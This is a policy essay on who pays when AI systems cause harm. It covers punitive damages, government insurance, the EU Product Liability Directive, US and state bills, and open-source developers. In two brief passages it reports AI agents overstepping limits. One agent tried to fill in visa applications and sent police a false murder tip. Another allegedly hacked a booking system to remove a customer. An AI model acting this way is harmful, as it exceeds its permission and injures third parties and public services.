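### Punitive damages for warning signs

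Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that reveals a risk of a disaster too large for anyone to pay for afterward.

Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion, and a 10 percent chance of causing a minor accident that reveals the danger. If a court would award $10 billion in punitive damages for the minor accident, the developer faces an expected cost of $1 billion while it can still pay.

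The proposal uses deterrence to address developers' lack of assets. It would not compensate the disaster's victims, because the punitive damages would normally go to whoever suffered the minor accident.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that courts have never used punitive damages this way and that the Constitution may not allow it. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, but in this example they could be thousands of times the compensation. Trout also doubts that courts could estimate the larger risk consistently.

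Kahn reports that one of Anthropic's agents recently tried to fill in visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Neither act did much damage, and a jury would have little basis for deciding how much either one raised the risk of a catastrophe. The best reply on Weil's behalf is that even a rough charge may be better than waiting for a disaster that bankrupts the developer.

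### The government as insurer

Trout proposes that the government cover these disasters and charge developers a fee before each large training run. Nuclear operators once paid a similar fee, but the government based it on a plant's maximum power output, so operators could not lower it by taking more care. An AI developer's fee would depend on the estimated risk. If experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at one in 10,000, the fee might be $100 million, and halving the risk would save the developer $50 million.

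The estimates would come from regular surveys of experts, including the developers' own experts. Each expert would give an estimate and predict how the others would answer. Experts whose answers were more common than the group had predicted would earn more. In theory, this rewards honesty if the experts expect most of the others to be honest.

Developers would still have a reason to understate the risk. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee, filling most of the panel with independent experts, and heavily fining collusion. He accepts that the method needs more testing.

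Taxpayers might reasonably object to insuring some of the world's richest companies. Trout answers that governments help the victims of major disasters anyway, so they may as well charge for the risk beforehand. Government insurance is also the only proposal here that could pay for a loss the size of the pandemic, though no government could compensate anyone for human extinction.

### What each rule would pay

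The table applies some of these rules to earlier examples. For Anthropic, it assumes $210 billion in cash and $300 billion of suppliers' claims. It also assumes that shareholders and rivals could pay their shares of the two smaller losses.

| Rule | AI group, $200 million | Anthropic, $125 billion | Anthropic, $16 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | 15% | 49% | 1.3% |
| $2 billion of compulsory insurance | 100%, if the service company must hold it | 50% | 1.3% |
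| Shareholders pay in proportion | 100% | 100% | Uncertain, since they would owe nine times the value of their shares |
| Victims rank ahead of all other creditors | 15% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Rivals pay the excess and have $2 trillion between them | 15%, since the loss is probably too small to qualify | 100% | 14% |

A rule that works well for one victim may therefore do nothing for another.

### Europe's new product liability law

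The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but courts can presume some of these facts when the technology makes them too hard to prove. The victim does not have to prove negligence. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses.

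Victims also have more defendants to claim from. If a small company builds a defective product around a defective AI model, the company and the model's developer can each be liable for the whole loss. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can usually claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in Europe.

The directive protects victims much less when every liable firm is insolvent. Member states may then use existing compensation schemes or create new ones, preferably without public money, but they are not required to. The directive also does not require developers to buy insurance. A patient in a country without a scheme could therefore win a claim under the new law and still go unpaid. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

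### American bills

American proposals focus more on changing who is liable than on whether the liable parties can pay. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let victims bring federal product liability claims over AI systems. The bill would also require foreign developers to register an agent, according to its text on congress.wiki. That would make them easier to sue, but it would not bring their assets to the United States. A year later, senators from both parties were still pressing for civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

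An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers instead. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that it would cover models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. The bill would limit lawsuits over disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer must have published safety reports and must not have acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill was before the legislature in April 2026. Under such a law, victims of a developer that was careless but not reckless could go unpaid even if the developer had $210 billion in the bank.

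Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) uses a similar threshold for the opposite purpose. This model bill for state legislatures would make a frontier developer strictly liable if its AI killed 100 people, seriously injured 500, badly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused $1 billion of property damage. If one frontier developer built on another's model, victims could collect the whole sum from either. The bill would also cancel contracts that make smaller companies cover a frontier developer's liabilities. But the institute's summary lists no duty to hold insurance or minimum assets, so payment would still depend on what the liable developers owned.

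California's disclosure law, SB 53, does neither. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that it caps financial penalties at $1 million. Such penalties go to the state.

### What the developers want

OpenAI supports the Illinois bill. Anthropic took a different position on liability in October 2026, after its draft of a federal AI safety law leaked. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He added that the draft's risk threshold would not absolve companies of liability.

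Safety advocates attacked the draft for other reasons, including the limits it placed on state safety laws and the difficulty of blocking a dangerous model. Anthropic said it would revise the text, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In November it delayed training its next model and called for mandatory checks on AI, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*

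If Congress kept state liability law as Cimino described, families could keep suing developers for negligence, which matters to those suing now. But that would not help them collect from a company with no money. Mandatory checks could prevent some injuries, but they would not compensate people who are injured anyway.

### Small and open-source developers

Heavy financial requirements could shut out developers who do more good than harm. In Shavell's example, full insurance costs $10,000, so someone with $8,000 cannot buy it even if the activity is worth $50,000 to him. The argument is stronger for open-source AI, because most of the benefit goes to people who use the model for free, and the programmer who gives it away may have no income to pay a premium. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development and might push AI companies to compete with their own customers.

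The Texas evidence is partly reassuring because the producers that left tended to have worse records. But an insurer that could not tell a careful start-up from a careless one would have to charge them similar prices, and the careful one might leave too. Trout also warns that if captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover, counted as insurance, the largest companies would cover themselves and leave everyone else without an insurance market.

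Most of the proposals exempt small developers. Trout's insurance law would apply only to frontier AI, and the Future of Life Institute would exempt start-ups and university researchers. The EU directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. These exemptions protect useful work, but they also cover many of the developers least able to pay for an accident.

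In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) sees no good reason to excuse open-source developers from taking due care. He compares the idea to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from lawsuits. His argument that careless publishers should be liable is persuasive, but a victim still could not collect a large judgment from a publisher with $50,000 in savings.

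Open-source models also make it harder to decide who should buy the insurance. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Responsibility for such an incident might fall on the model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that adapted the agent or the user.

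A legislature could require the business that sells the finished agent to carry insurance, in an amount that rises with its sales. That business earns money from the agent and knows what job it will do, whereas someone who published the underlying model may not know who is using it or why. The pharmacy-software company would then need a policy covering wrong doses before signing up its first pharmacy, but the programmer whose free model it used would not need one.
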